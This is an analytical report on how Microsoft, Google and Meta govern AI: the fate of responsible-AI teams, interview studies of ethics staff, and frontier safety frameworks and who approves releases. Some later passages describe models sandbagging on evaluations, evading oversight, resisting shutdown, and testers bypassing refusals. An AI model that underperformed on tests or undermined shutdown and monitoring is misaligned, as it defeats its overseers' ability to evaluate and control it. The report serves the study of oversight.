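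Teams may have lost their jobs because they had already lost their influence, rather than the other way around. The Ethics and Society team still existed when it wrote its memo about Bing Image Creator, and employees say Microsoft ignored its main suggestions. Google released Bard against the advice of RESIN's reviewers before it split the team. Meta's Responsible AI team had already moved, shrunk and narrowed its work. Keeping these three teams open would not by itself have restored their influence.

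The closures could still have done damage, because even a weak team can collect evidence, train colleagues and make it harder for executives to say that nobody warned them. Closing one may also change what embedded staff expect to happen if they object, an effect that would be almost impossible to see from outside.

### Why Microsoft's central office survived

Microsoft closed Ethics and Society but kept its Office of Responsible AI. A spokesperson told Meyer that the company had increased the "scale and scope" of the office, and mentioned the office's reviews of sensitive uses and its work on public policy. Microsoft has not explained why it treated the two units differently, but their positions and jobs suggest some reasons.

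Montgomery, who was under pressure to release products, had authority over Ethics and Society but not over Crampton's office, which was in the legal department and had Brad Smith's support. To close that office, product group leaders would have had to persuade another powerful executive that Microsoft didn't need it.

The office also maintained the Responsible AI Standard, decided sensitive cases and answered regulators, and Microsoft could not easily drop this work. The company sells AI to businesses and governments, which want to know what rules it follows, and new laws were coming in Europe. Ethics and Society's work with designers may have been just as valuable, but no customer contract or government deadline depended on it.

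A less flattering explanation for why Microsoft kept the office is that product groups found it easier to work with than Ethics and Society. The office usually negotiated conditions for releases, and it did not stop Microsoft from launching its Bing chatbot in February 2023, a month before the company closed Ethics and Society. Still, the office's panel had delayed the release of voice-copying software for two years, so it could be an obstacle for product managers.

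Google's decision to split RESIN makes the explanation based on position less convincing, because RESIN was also outside the product groups and applied principles that Google had announced publicly. One difference is that most Google teams could choose whether to ask for a review, while Microsoft's rules applied throughout the company. Google could move its reviewers without rewriting the rules for every product group. If Microsoft had closed Crampton's office, it would have had to find another owner for rules its engineers already had to follow.

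## What interviews with responsible-AI staff show

Academic researchers have interviewed responsible-AI staff about their everyday work, usually without naming their employers. The problem interviewees keep describing is that they can find and measure a fault in a product, but someone else decides whether to fix it.

In the best recent overview, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. They found progress. In the early studies, staff tested for bias mainly when an enthusiast pushed for it or after a public scandal. From about 2023, more staff described set procedures, specialist jobs and review committees, and some companies counted good documentation towards performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies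 give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development.

Four studies draw on interviews with responsible-AI staff. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) studied "ethics owners", the people a company makes responsible for ethics. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared how staff worked with how they hoped to work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) looked for obstacles to applying a company's principles to its products. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) examined whether more formal procedures had given staff more say over products.

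| Study | Method and date | People interviewed | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | Interviews and fieldwork, published in 2019 | 17, at companies with over 1,000 employees | Companies fit ethics into their existing goals |
| Rakova and colleagues | Interviews in late 2019, then a workshop | 26, at 19 organisations | Most organisations act only under outside pressure |
| Ali and colleagues | Interviews, and about 40 hours observing talks and conferences in 2022 | 25, mostly current or former ethics staff | Staff without authority depend on persuasion and take personal risks |
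| Ahlawat and colleagues | Interviews from February to July 2023 | 26, at eight companies | Formal reviews help, but staff still struggle to change products unless the law, product quality or bad publicity is at stake |

### Persuasion

A responsible-AI team may have engineers, designers and managers but no product of its own. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues that the team was supposed to "go out and find the products to work with". The product groups that cooperated often had a personal interest in fairness and some time to spare. Groups without either could say no, and Google's optional reviews had the same weakness.

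Ali and colleagues call these staff "ethics entrepreneurs", adapting a term from sociology for people who try to change an institution from inside. One of them, "Dave", would find out who had the most influence in a product group before deciding whom to invite to a presentation. Another, "Kate", avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product.

Most interviewees found their colleagues friendly, and these tactics sometimes worked. But the tactics made the result depend on personalities, so two products with the same fault could be treated differently. A reorganisation could also undo months of relationship-building. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects the team had already tried.

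A drawback of Kate's approach is that staff who can raise a problem only by calling it a defect will have trouble objecting to a product that works as intended and still harms people. Metcalf and colleagues similarly warned in 2019 that the industry's older commitments, including its faith in markets and technical solutions, might absorb its commitment to ethics.

### Metrics that reward launches

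Many technology companies have a "North Star" metric, a main figure that every team is supposed to help raise, such as revenue or monthly users. Managers use such figures to judge teams and promote people, but the figures don't count harms that a team prevented.

Ali and colleagues interviewed an intern who had worked at a company that made its money from user engagement. His job was to look for proof that harm linked to the platform would cost the company more than slowing the spread of some material would. He never saw evidence that strong, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to finding it. Only the people who wanted caution had to prove their case, so the company favored engagement by default.

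Fairness is also hard to turn into a target. Engineers who tried a fairness tool would ask what score they needed, "80%? 85%?", and often there was no answer in the law or the research. In *Ethics Owners*, Moss and Metcalf (2020) attribute much of the difficulty to technology companies being good at solutions that work at any scale, while the harms depend on particular circumstances.

A good fairness metric may not lead to any change in the product. One team in *Minimum Viable Ethics* got a fairness measure into the software its company used to compare versions of a product, but a member said that getting people to act on it was a separate problem. Measuring a fault rarely upsets anyone, but fixing it may take weeks of engineering or remove a feature that the sales staff want, and the product group decides whether to fix it. Facebook's Fairness Flow had the same limitation.

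### Reviews that come too late

An applied scientist described to Ahlawat and colleagues being brought in three months before a major product launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so a formal process doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it in time.

By that stage, usually only quick remedies are left, such as a list of blocked words. One company added such a list before publicly demonstrating its new products, and it broke other systems. Another interviewee had learned to recommend only changes that a team could still make. That is a sensible way to be useful, but it means the reviewer has given up on deeper faults before the discussion starts.

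Staff win some of these arguments. In a dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers because people might misuse them. The product team refused to limit a feature it considered exciting and easy to sell, but accepted the stricter advice for other parts of the system.

Secrecy and understaffing, not just carelessness, can make reviews late. Some product groups kept their launch dates secret even from their reviewers, and others had too few reviewers. Deng and colleagues write that many studies have found responsible-AI teams severely understaffed, and they cite recent interviewees who had time only for superficial tests of bias.

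### The cost of objecting

Eleven of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in a model about to go into use, and it took their results to persuade the company to create a full-time team. Some volunteers risked their careers to do this work.

Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He realised that if a serious problem came up near a launch, he would have to tell the team to stop, and nothing would protect him if he did. He also thought that people in his position were often too junior to be responsible for such a decision. Other interviewees pointed to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as evidence of what could happen to people who spoke up, particularly those from marginalised groups, who often felt the strongest duty to do so.

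There is little sign that this has improved. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), another interview study, describes "ethical fatigue" among people who keep raising fairness in companies that reward speed. One participant said they were "tired of bringing up fairness when every meeting ends with KPIs and deadlines" (KPIs, or key performance indicators, are the figures managers use to judge a team). Women and members of racial minorities reported extra strain when colleagues expected them to represent everyone missing from the room.

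### Law, customers and crises

The most effective ally for responsible-AI staff is often a lawyer. An interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Executives can weigh the concrete cost of a fine or lawsuit more easily than a harm that might never happen.

But staff who rely on the law may do only what the law requires. A product manager working on fairness said that if a change would hurt the product and there was no near-term legal risk, there was "virtually no way" to get it done. Another interviewee's team had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the company moved it to compliance. Ahlawat and colleagues call this "minimum viable ethics", a play on "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can release.

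Customer demand can also help responsible-AI work win support. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which work on explaining AI decisions got more support once managers saw that customers wanted it. But such demand tends to favour large groups of users. An engineer who wanted to promote local civic content met resistance because a "little sliver of content" would not affect the product team's main targets.

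During crises such as elections or public unrest, companies briefly let responsible-AI staff change models in ways that product groups would normally resist. One emergency fix for sensitive content grew into a lasting project. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed tried to gain the same influence without a crisis by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

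Interviewees disagree about how much regulation helps. One ethics owner in the 2019 study thought a lack of regulation made ethics work easier to organise. Four years later, Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that regulation would make executives take the work more seriously, though some feared clumsy rules, such as requiring every platform to collect demographic data. The later view is probably the better guide, because by then more staff had seen how little they could achieve without legal backing.

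A company can satisfy a regulator with committees and paperwork without changing its products. Deng and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance." They note that legal scholars have documented it in employment discrimination and privacy, and they suspect it has already begun in responsible AI. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) quotes a similar finding from *Owning Ethics*, that showing that a company takes ethics seriously can matter more than changing a product.

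Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* about what had led companies to take responsible AI more seriously. They found "conflicting and varied factors" and no steps that were guaranteed to work.

### Executive sponsors or formal authority

The sharpest disagreement is over whether responsible-AI staff most need support from powerful leaders or authority of their own. Many of the ethics owners in 2019 stressed commitment from senior leaders. In 2023, people at several companies said that particular executives had secured them money and staff and backed them when a product group resisted. Dave had once heard that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics part of a North Star metric.

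The case for formal authority is strongest in the workshop that Rakova and colleagues held after their interviews. Thirteen groups discussed an imaginary AI company, and several wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to outside board members, to be able to veto a system. Nobody could overrule a veto for other reasons. Because the participants already cared about responsible AI, their proposal shows what they felt they lacked, but not whether such a veto would work.

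Some staff don't want the final say. Several described their job to Ahlawat and colleagues as giving product managers good information. One was frustrated by ethical compromises but still thought product managers should decide, since they also had to consider cost and usefulness.

The evidence suggests that support from leaders comes first and compulsory review follows. At one company, ethics reviews were optional at first, and staff went around "banging on virtual doors" to find teams willing to take part. The reviews later became compulsory, with support from the company's leaders. Creating that rule required a sponsor, but once it existed, staff no longer had to persuade each product group. Ahlawat and colleagues add that sponsorship matters less for technical tools, because two willing teams can adopt one without senior approval.

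Whoever grants a responsible-AI team authority can usually take it back. One interviewee said that a team's work could be "wiped out overnight" if the people in power changed their minds. Even when a review is compulsory, the reviewers may have no right to refuse approval, as the scientist with three months found. Deng and colleagues recommend explicit decision-making authority, but report that formal review boards remain fairly rare and often lack it.

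### Whom the researchers could not reach

These studies rely on people who agreed to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and completed 25 interviews. Some of the others had signed non-disclosure agreements or had been warned by company lawyers not to talk. Frustrated staff may be more willing to talk than contented ones, which would make the jobs look worse than they are. However, people involved in the most serious disputes may be the least free to speak.

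Only four of those 25 people worked in machine learning without an ethics role, so the researchers also heard little from the other side of the argument. One of the four was a director who had never felt a need to consult his company's fairness team and said ethical problems rarely surfaced there, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible-AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. Six replies are far too few for an estimate, but they suggest that some of these teams are almost unknown to the people they need to persuade.

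Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed ten project and product managers, but all of them worked on AI ethics. They did not seek out legal or policy staff, even though interviewees considered lawyers very influential. The omission matters for Microsoft, whose Office of Responsible AI began in the legal department. People who write binding rules from there may have much more influence than the engineers and researchers in this sample.

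None of the four studies compares products that went through a review with similar products that did not. Deng and colleagues counted 106 papers in the field based on interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two with controlled experiments. Most of the papers concern older kinds of AI, so their findings may not hold for chatbots. A company could fill part of the gap from its own records. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a product update exceeds a limit for bias and gets approved anyway.

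### Findings that point to Microsoft, Google or Meta

Since the employers are anonymous, these studies can't be used to rank the three companies. Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed may have worked at Microsoft, however. They described a compulsory impact assessment that sent any "sensitive use" to a committee for approval. The term is Microsoft's and the process closely matches its own, though another company could have copied both. These interviewees mostly liked the system and thought it caught problems that others would miss. Most of the people in the study had nothing like it.

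The evidence on Meta is weaker. Half of the people interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* worked at social media companies, and some participants said their companies had whole teams working on legal requirements such as fair ad delivery. That resembles Meta's work on housing ads, but other companies deliver targeted ads too.

Microsoft and Google also have links to the research. Five of the nine people who wrote the 2026 review work at Microsoft Research, which also lists *Owning Ethics* on its website, and one of the researchers behind *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* worked at Google. These ties may have helped the researchers understand the jobs they studied. They could also have made the researchers less critical, but their conclusions show little sign of that.

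In the review, practitioners credited Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a manual for designing AI products, with revealing risks to customers that they had overlooked. Early studies found few users of free model-testing software such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and Google's What-If Tool, but Deng and colleagues found that practitioners have been adopting such toolkits since 2023. Engineers at other companies can use these tools, and doing so doesn't require Microsoft or Google to delay a launch.

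## Who decides on frontier risks at the three companies

At Microsoft, senior executives decide whether to release a model that could help someone cause mass harm, and the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the procedure they follow. At Google, a forum inside DeepMind approves new models. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team before it published its first rules for such models, so it had no central office that could make these decisions.

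The rules go by different names, but all are frontier frameworks. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and a company first tried it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with a published framework. Microsoft traces its framework to voluntary commitments that it and fifteen other AI companies made in May 2024.

### A Microsoft model that can hack

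Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, covers five dangers: a model could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help them carry out destructive cyberattacks, do expert work (including AI research) on its own, escape human control, or manipulate people on a large scale.

When Microsoft trains a large general-purpose model, it first runs benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, for six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. These tests don't measure hacking, but Microsoft treats high scores as "leading indicators" of danger, because a model that writes excellent software and uses tools without help may also be good at finding flaws in other people's software.

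Microsoft runs these tests during and after the main phase of training, after later fine-tuning, and before release. It then repeats them at least every six months, because new tools and further training can make an old model more capable. A benchmark normally qualifies only if the best models score below 70% on it, so Microsoft has to keep finding harder ones.

General tests are a sensible first filter for a company with many small, fast models that pose little danger. But a model trained mainly to hack might get unremarkable scores in most of the six subjects. Microsoft plans to replace the general tests with more direct ones as those improve.

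If the model does well enough to cause concern, Microsoft tests its hacking ability directly. To get the most out of the model, testers may train it further on hacking, connect it to useful tools, or run several copies as a team, with about the resources a real attacker would have. A model that fails when simply asked to break into a network may succeed with this help. The testers also record their assumptions and any doubts about their methods. Experts independent of the model's developers decide whether to bring in outsiders.

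Microsoft then gives the model one of four ratings for cyberattacks:

| Rating | What the model can do for an attacker | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Collect public information about threats, but not meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Release under the ordinary responsible-AI rules |
| Medium | Help an unskilled person with phishing and similar tricks by automating parts of the planning | Release under the ordinary responsible-AI rules |
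| High | Help someone of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks, for example by finding chains of unknown software flaws | Further review and safeguards before release |
| Critical | Help an unskilled person exploit major flaws, or help well-funded experts break into hardened targets | Further review and safeguards, with the strictest security |

This scale has a gap in the middle. A model that could carry out a routine break-in at a small firm would exceed the medium rating, which covers planning but not execution. It might still fall short of "highly disruptive". The testers' judgement would then determine whether the model needed the extra review.

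The imaginary model gets a high rating, so Microsoft tightens the model's security. The company encrypts the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and limits who can reach them. Specialists test these defenses by trying to steal the weights. At this level Microsoft aims to withstand most criminal groups and dishonest insiders. Security has to come first because someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model privately.

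Microsoft also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitors how people use it, and may release it to trusted users first. It then tests the model again, and the rating must fall to low or medium, although the model's underlying abilities may not have changed. The second rating mainly reflects how much of those abilities a user can still reach, so it depends on how hard the testers try to get around the refusals.

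If Microsoft can't reduce a risk enough, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until it can. This is much stricter than its older fairness rules, under which a team could launch speech software with a known accuracy gap if it recorded the reasons and told customers. But the framework does not assign anyone to declare a pause.

### Other companies' models

Microsoft's framework mainly covers models the company develops itself, which leaves out some of the most important models in its products. It applies to another company's model only if Microsoft has changed it substantially, using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the cut-off is a third of 10²⁵ calculations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

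For example, if OpenAI had used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, Microsoft could use up to 10²⁵ more to adapt it without triggering these tests. Microsoft would still have to review the finished product under its ordinary rules, but it would presumably rely on OpenAI for much of the evidence about what a criminal could do with the model.

The joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review OpenAI's most capable models before Microsoft used them, could have covered this gap. The framework doesn't mention the board, so outsiders reading it can't tell who at Microsoft, if anyone, can refuse an OpenAI model because of frontier risk.

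### The executives and the Chief Responsible AI Officer

Once the safeguards are in place, Microsoft staff write a recommendation for release. They have to argue that the risk is low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation will allow a secure release. The recommendation goes to the "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or to their delegates, who make the final decision.

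The executives must also judge whether staff made an honest attempt to find out what the model could do. This rule is valuable because the easiest way to get a low rating is to test the model superficially. But it would be difficult to apply without technical advice from someone who didn't write the recommendation.

Microsoft does not name the executives. Brad Smith and Kevin Scott are the obvious candidates because they lead the Responsible AI Council, but the framework also allows "delegates" to decide, which makes the answer much less certain. A delegate could be Natasha Crampton or a vice president in the division that built the model. The framework requires the decision about outside testers to be independent of the developers, but does not require this for the decision to release.

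There is a good argument for giving the decision to top executives. Holding back a major model could cost a great deal of money, and a junior official's refusal might quickly be overruled. Executives have the authority to uphold a refusal, and they cannot later claim they didn't know. But they also have the strongest reasons to launch. In 2022 John Montgomery named Scott as one of the two leaders pressing his organisation to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

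The framework gives Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, one explicit role, which is to review updates before the company adopts them. She does not have to approve them, and the framework has no procedure for what happens if she objects. Microsoft must publish any material revision within 30 days of adopting it, so outsiders could see that the company had weakened a rule but not whether Crampton had argued against it.

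Her office still plays a large part in the system around the framework. Teams receive the frontier rules through the Responsible AI Standard, and every model rated low or medium goes back to the ordinary responsible-AI programme. The office has therefore gained some influence over how Microsoft handles frontier risk, but it does not make the final decision on any model.

This probably isn't a loss of power, because senior leaders already decided the hardest cases under the older procedure for sensitive uses. Under the frontier framework, too, specialists advise and executives decide.

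Employees who think the process has gone wrong can report it, anonymously if they like, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation. The framework is also subject to internal audit and board oversight. But these are the company's existing channels, and Shane Jones had little success with internal reports about Copilot Designer until he made his complaints public.

### Google's unnamed decision-makers

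The same model would follow a similar path at Google, but the thresholds are less concrete. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody added safeguards. It has one such level for hacking, which a model reaches if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

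Google runs early tests for each danger and sets an alert threshold below the critical level. When a model reaches that threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. If the model has reached the critical level, its developers must write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. Google releases the model to outsiders only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees.

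The framework does not identify this function. Its governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and "escalation procedures". In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomed several other changes in the April 2026 version but called this section thin, pointing out that Google had not explained who could block a release or what would happen if its teams disagreed.

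DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to a separate document, Google's progress report from that February. The forum is therefore very likely the function in question, although neither document connects the two. Google hasn't named the forum's members or explained how they reach a decision.

The February 2025 version of Google's framework was more specific. It listed DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council as examples of bodies that could approve the response to an alert. Most of the Responsible Innovation team (RESIN) had moved to Trust and Safety in 2024, so the third council gave the older line of work at least a possible route into frontier decisions. The 2026 version names none of the three. They may still do the same job, but Google no longer publicly commits to that.

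AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) dates that earlier version to 4 February 2025, the day Google removed the list of excluded applications from its AI Principles. Google thus strengthened one set of rules while it loosened another. The framework doesn't replace the dropped list, because it covers what a model could do if criminals misused it or it escaped control. If a government bought software to choose targets for armed drones and the software worked as intended, the sale might not cross any of Google's thresholds.

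### The link to the AI Principles reviewers

Google presents the two systems as complementary. Google DeepMind's web page *Frontier safety* describes using the framework alongside the AI Principles. Google's other responsibility practices cover the less extreme risks. This arrangement divides the subjects between the systems but gives the people who apply the principles no explicit vote on a dangerous model.

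Some people at Google work on both responsible AI and frontier risks. Helen King, the vice president in charge of responsible AI at DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the third version of the frontier framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The team that Google was preparing to move from DeepMind to global affairs in August 2026 tested models for biological and nuclear dangers and studied the psychological effects of chatbots.

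That move brings some of the frontier testers into the division where RESIN began. If the Launch Review forum has stayed in DeepMind, those testers now work in a different division from the people who approve models. A tester who found that a model could help with a biological weapon would have to persuade those people, probably without the daily contact with Gemini's developers that some of the team feared losing. The testers would also have more distance from managers who want to launch. Google could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing which team supplies the evidence, who sits on the forum, and whether the testers can appeal.

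### Comparing a model with its competitors

Google's decision-makers have a lot of discretion even after a model reaches a critical level. They can consider what other companies have released. If a competitor's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Microsoft also considers how much help a model gives beyond the tools and free models already available.

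The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If anyone can download a model that finds serious software flaws, restricting access to a similar one does less good. But every company could make the same argument, and each release with weak safeguards would make the next easier to justify. Similar models are also rarely identical, so a hacker who fails with one can try another.

Google's rules on security have a similar weakness. The framework recommends protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups for models that reach the hacking level. It recommends much stronger protection for models that could fully automate AI research, but adds that the whole industry would have to adopt it. Google is right that its own restraint would achieve less if a competitor's weights were easy to steal, but the condition gives its decision-makers a reason to accept less than the recommended level.

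A precise threshold, such as a maximum success rate in a particular test, would give a cautious reviewer a specific limit to cite. Under a standard like "acceptable" risk, the result depends much more on who makes the judgement and what they stand to lose. Google acknowledges that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis", and describes the aim as balancing safety with innovation.

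Outsiders have a limited role at both companies. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and commissioned assessments from independent firms, including Apollo Research. These testers can find problems the company missed, and a bad result would be awkward to ignore, but neither framework gives them the power to stop a release.

### Gemini 4 Argon

In autumn 2026, Google initially released Gemini 4 Argon, one of its most important models, only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to prevent hackers from misusing it (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 1 October). It also gave the US government early access. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely required "a phased approach".

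The decision on Argon contrasts with the one on Bard, which Google opened to the public in 2023 after RESIN's director removed two reviewers' recommendation to block it. Argon was Google's most powerful model, so the company had a lot to gain from a wide release, but that did not decide the outcome.

The cases also differ in other ways. Bard's critics worried about many kinds of bad advice, while a model that helps hackers presents a narrower danger that security experts can test. Google could also let some customers use Argon straight away, such as cybersecurity experts, who might benefit greatly from it. A company sacrifices much less by phasing a release than by refusing to release a model at all. It is also unclear whether a safety body demanded the restriction or Google's product leaders chose it.

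Google published its evidence in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It tested the model for each danger in the framework, had outsiders test it too, and examined whether people could get round the model's safeguards. It also considered whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which would make a dangerous model look safe.

In the report, Google also found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research and development, though AI had automated some parts of the work, with people still involved. This matters because the framework has a critical level for models whose use substantially speeds up AI progress. Google decides whether a model has reached that level partly from information about its own progress. That is reasonable, since no outsider knows as much about its research, but it makes the result hard for outsiders to check.

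### Loss of control

The two companies differ most over loss of control. Microsoft added it to its framework in the 2026 update, which followed new rules in the European Union, California and New York. The company defines it as a model's ability to undermine human control so far that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model. Microsoft has not set any thresholds for it. The company is still researching how to test for loss of control and manipulation before release, and how much of each risk to accept.

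A tester who saw a Microsoft model trying to avoid being switched off would therefore have no scale for rating that behaviour. Microsoft's general promise to pause if it can't reduce a risk might still apply. In practice, the tester would have to persuade the executives that the behaviour was serious, without the automatic review that follows a high rating for hacking.

Microsoft's autonomy ratings fill only part of the gap, because they measure how much a model can do and not whether it obeys. A weaker model might still hide its mistakes. A model gets a high rating if it can do several days' worth of varied work unaided, or the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level. It gets a critical rating if it can automate the whole process of AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

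A model reaches one of Google's risk thresholds when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically assesses this danger, including the danger from using the model inside the company. If necessary, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the written reasoning the model produces as it works.

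The GovAI post called this definition "notably vague" because Google doesn't specify which tests would show that a model had met it. The criticism is fair, but even a vague threshold obliges Google to act once its staff believe a model has reached it. Microsoft has not yet made an equivalent commitment, though it could argue that no threshold is better than a meaningless one.

### Meta after its Responsible AI team

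Under Meta's first frontier framework, published in February 2025, a leadership team could approve a release, demand more tests or require more safeguards. The framework did not take any authority from Meta's Responsible AI team, which never had a veto over launches and which Meta had broken up in November 2023.

Meta now has an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares companies' safety documents, and uses this framework alongside those from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper places Meta's Muse Spark model in a newer phase of safety reporting, in which companies describe thresholds, outside tests and the route to release much more explicitly than OpenAI did for GPT-4.

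Clearer documents help outsiders check a company's promises, but they are different from an office with its own leader and staff, who can remember past decisions and argue for the rules when a launch is close. Meta has no obvious person to play even the limited part that Crampton plays at Microsoft.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI, which mainly build frontier models, created roles specifically for frontier risks. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were strong enough for its abilities, so the officer could withhold approval. OpenAI's head of preparedness leads the company's testing for severe dangers, but under its 2025 Preparedness Framework the chief executive or a delegate made the final decision, after advice from an internal Safety Advisory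 Group. Both roles are narrow, and their main duties begin when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. Crampton's job is far broader, covering thousands of ordinary products, but the Responsible Scaling Officer had a clearer power to stop a release than she has under Microsoft's framework. Anthropic has also promised to seek outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances, a commitment Google had not made, according to the GovAI post.

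### Frontier work and everyday harms

Frontier governance could be an extension of responsible AI, or a separate line of work that draws attention away from everyday harms such as bias and bad advice.

Microsoft's documents support the first view. The company uses the same basic method for both, which is to identify a risk, measure it, reduce it and test again. The frontier framework also requires staff to record other problems they find in a model, such as bias, for the people who will build products with it. A frontier review can therefore give an ordinary product team better information about the model than it could have collected on its own.

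The rules on stopping a release fit the second view better. A model that sorts job applications and marks down women's résumés, but can't help anyone build a weapon or attack a network, would get low frontier ratings throughout. Microsoft would leave the bias to its ordinary programme and to the people who build the final product, because such problems depend on local laws and on how a customer uses the model. Under the 2022 fairness rules, the gap in how the model rates men and women would not by itself have obliged the product team to cancel the launch.

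There is good reason for a strict rule on frontier risk, because nobody can undo an attack with a biological weapon, whereas a company can correct a biased hiring program and a court can compensate the applicants. But that doesn't justify a weak rule for everyday harms. It is hard to set one limit for bias that makes sense in every product, but a company could also promise to pause a hiring product until the gap between groups fell below a limit suited to hiring.

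The companies publish too little about staff, money and executives' time to show whether frontier work takes attention from everyday harms. Microsoft does not seem to have cut back its ordinary reviews, since it now reviews nearly twice as many generative AI cases a year as it did in 2024, before it adopted its frontier framework. However, each case may get less attention.

Google's public emphasis has moved somewhat. Its 2026 responsible-AI report concentrates on agents and frontier risks, but still covers older subjects, including mental health, children and the accuracy of answers. A better test of the shift would compare how many people worked on each subject before and after the frontier frameworks, and how often each kind of review delayed a product.

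Meta's chatbot rules show why everyday harms need their own decision-makers. Meta already had a frontier framework when Reuters revealed in August 2025 that the rules allowed romantic conversations with children. Such conversations require no information about weapons or hacking, so the chatbot could have passed even a perfect frontier review. Senior staff had approved the rules, so the case doesn't show that frontier work distracted anyone at Meta.

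Manipulation is the risk that product review and frontier review are most likely to both miss. Google's critical level for manipulation, which it describes as exploratory, covers a model that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. A chatbot that makes a few thousand lonely users dependent on it might not reach that scale, although it could seriously harm each of them. Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy covers emotional dependence, while its frontier framework tracks large-scale manipulation without any thresholds. If emotional dependence on a product gradually grew into large-scale manipulation, someone would have to notice and move the case from the product reviewers to the executives. Microsoft's framework provides for a new assessment when a model's risks change materially, but the first signs would probably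 appear in complaints about the product.
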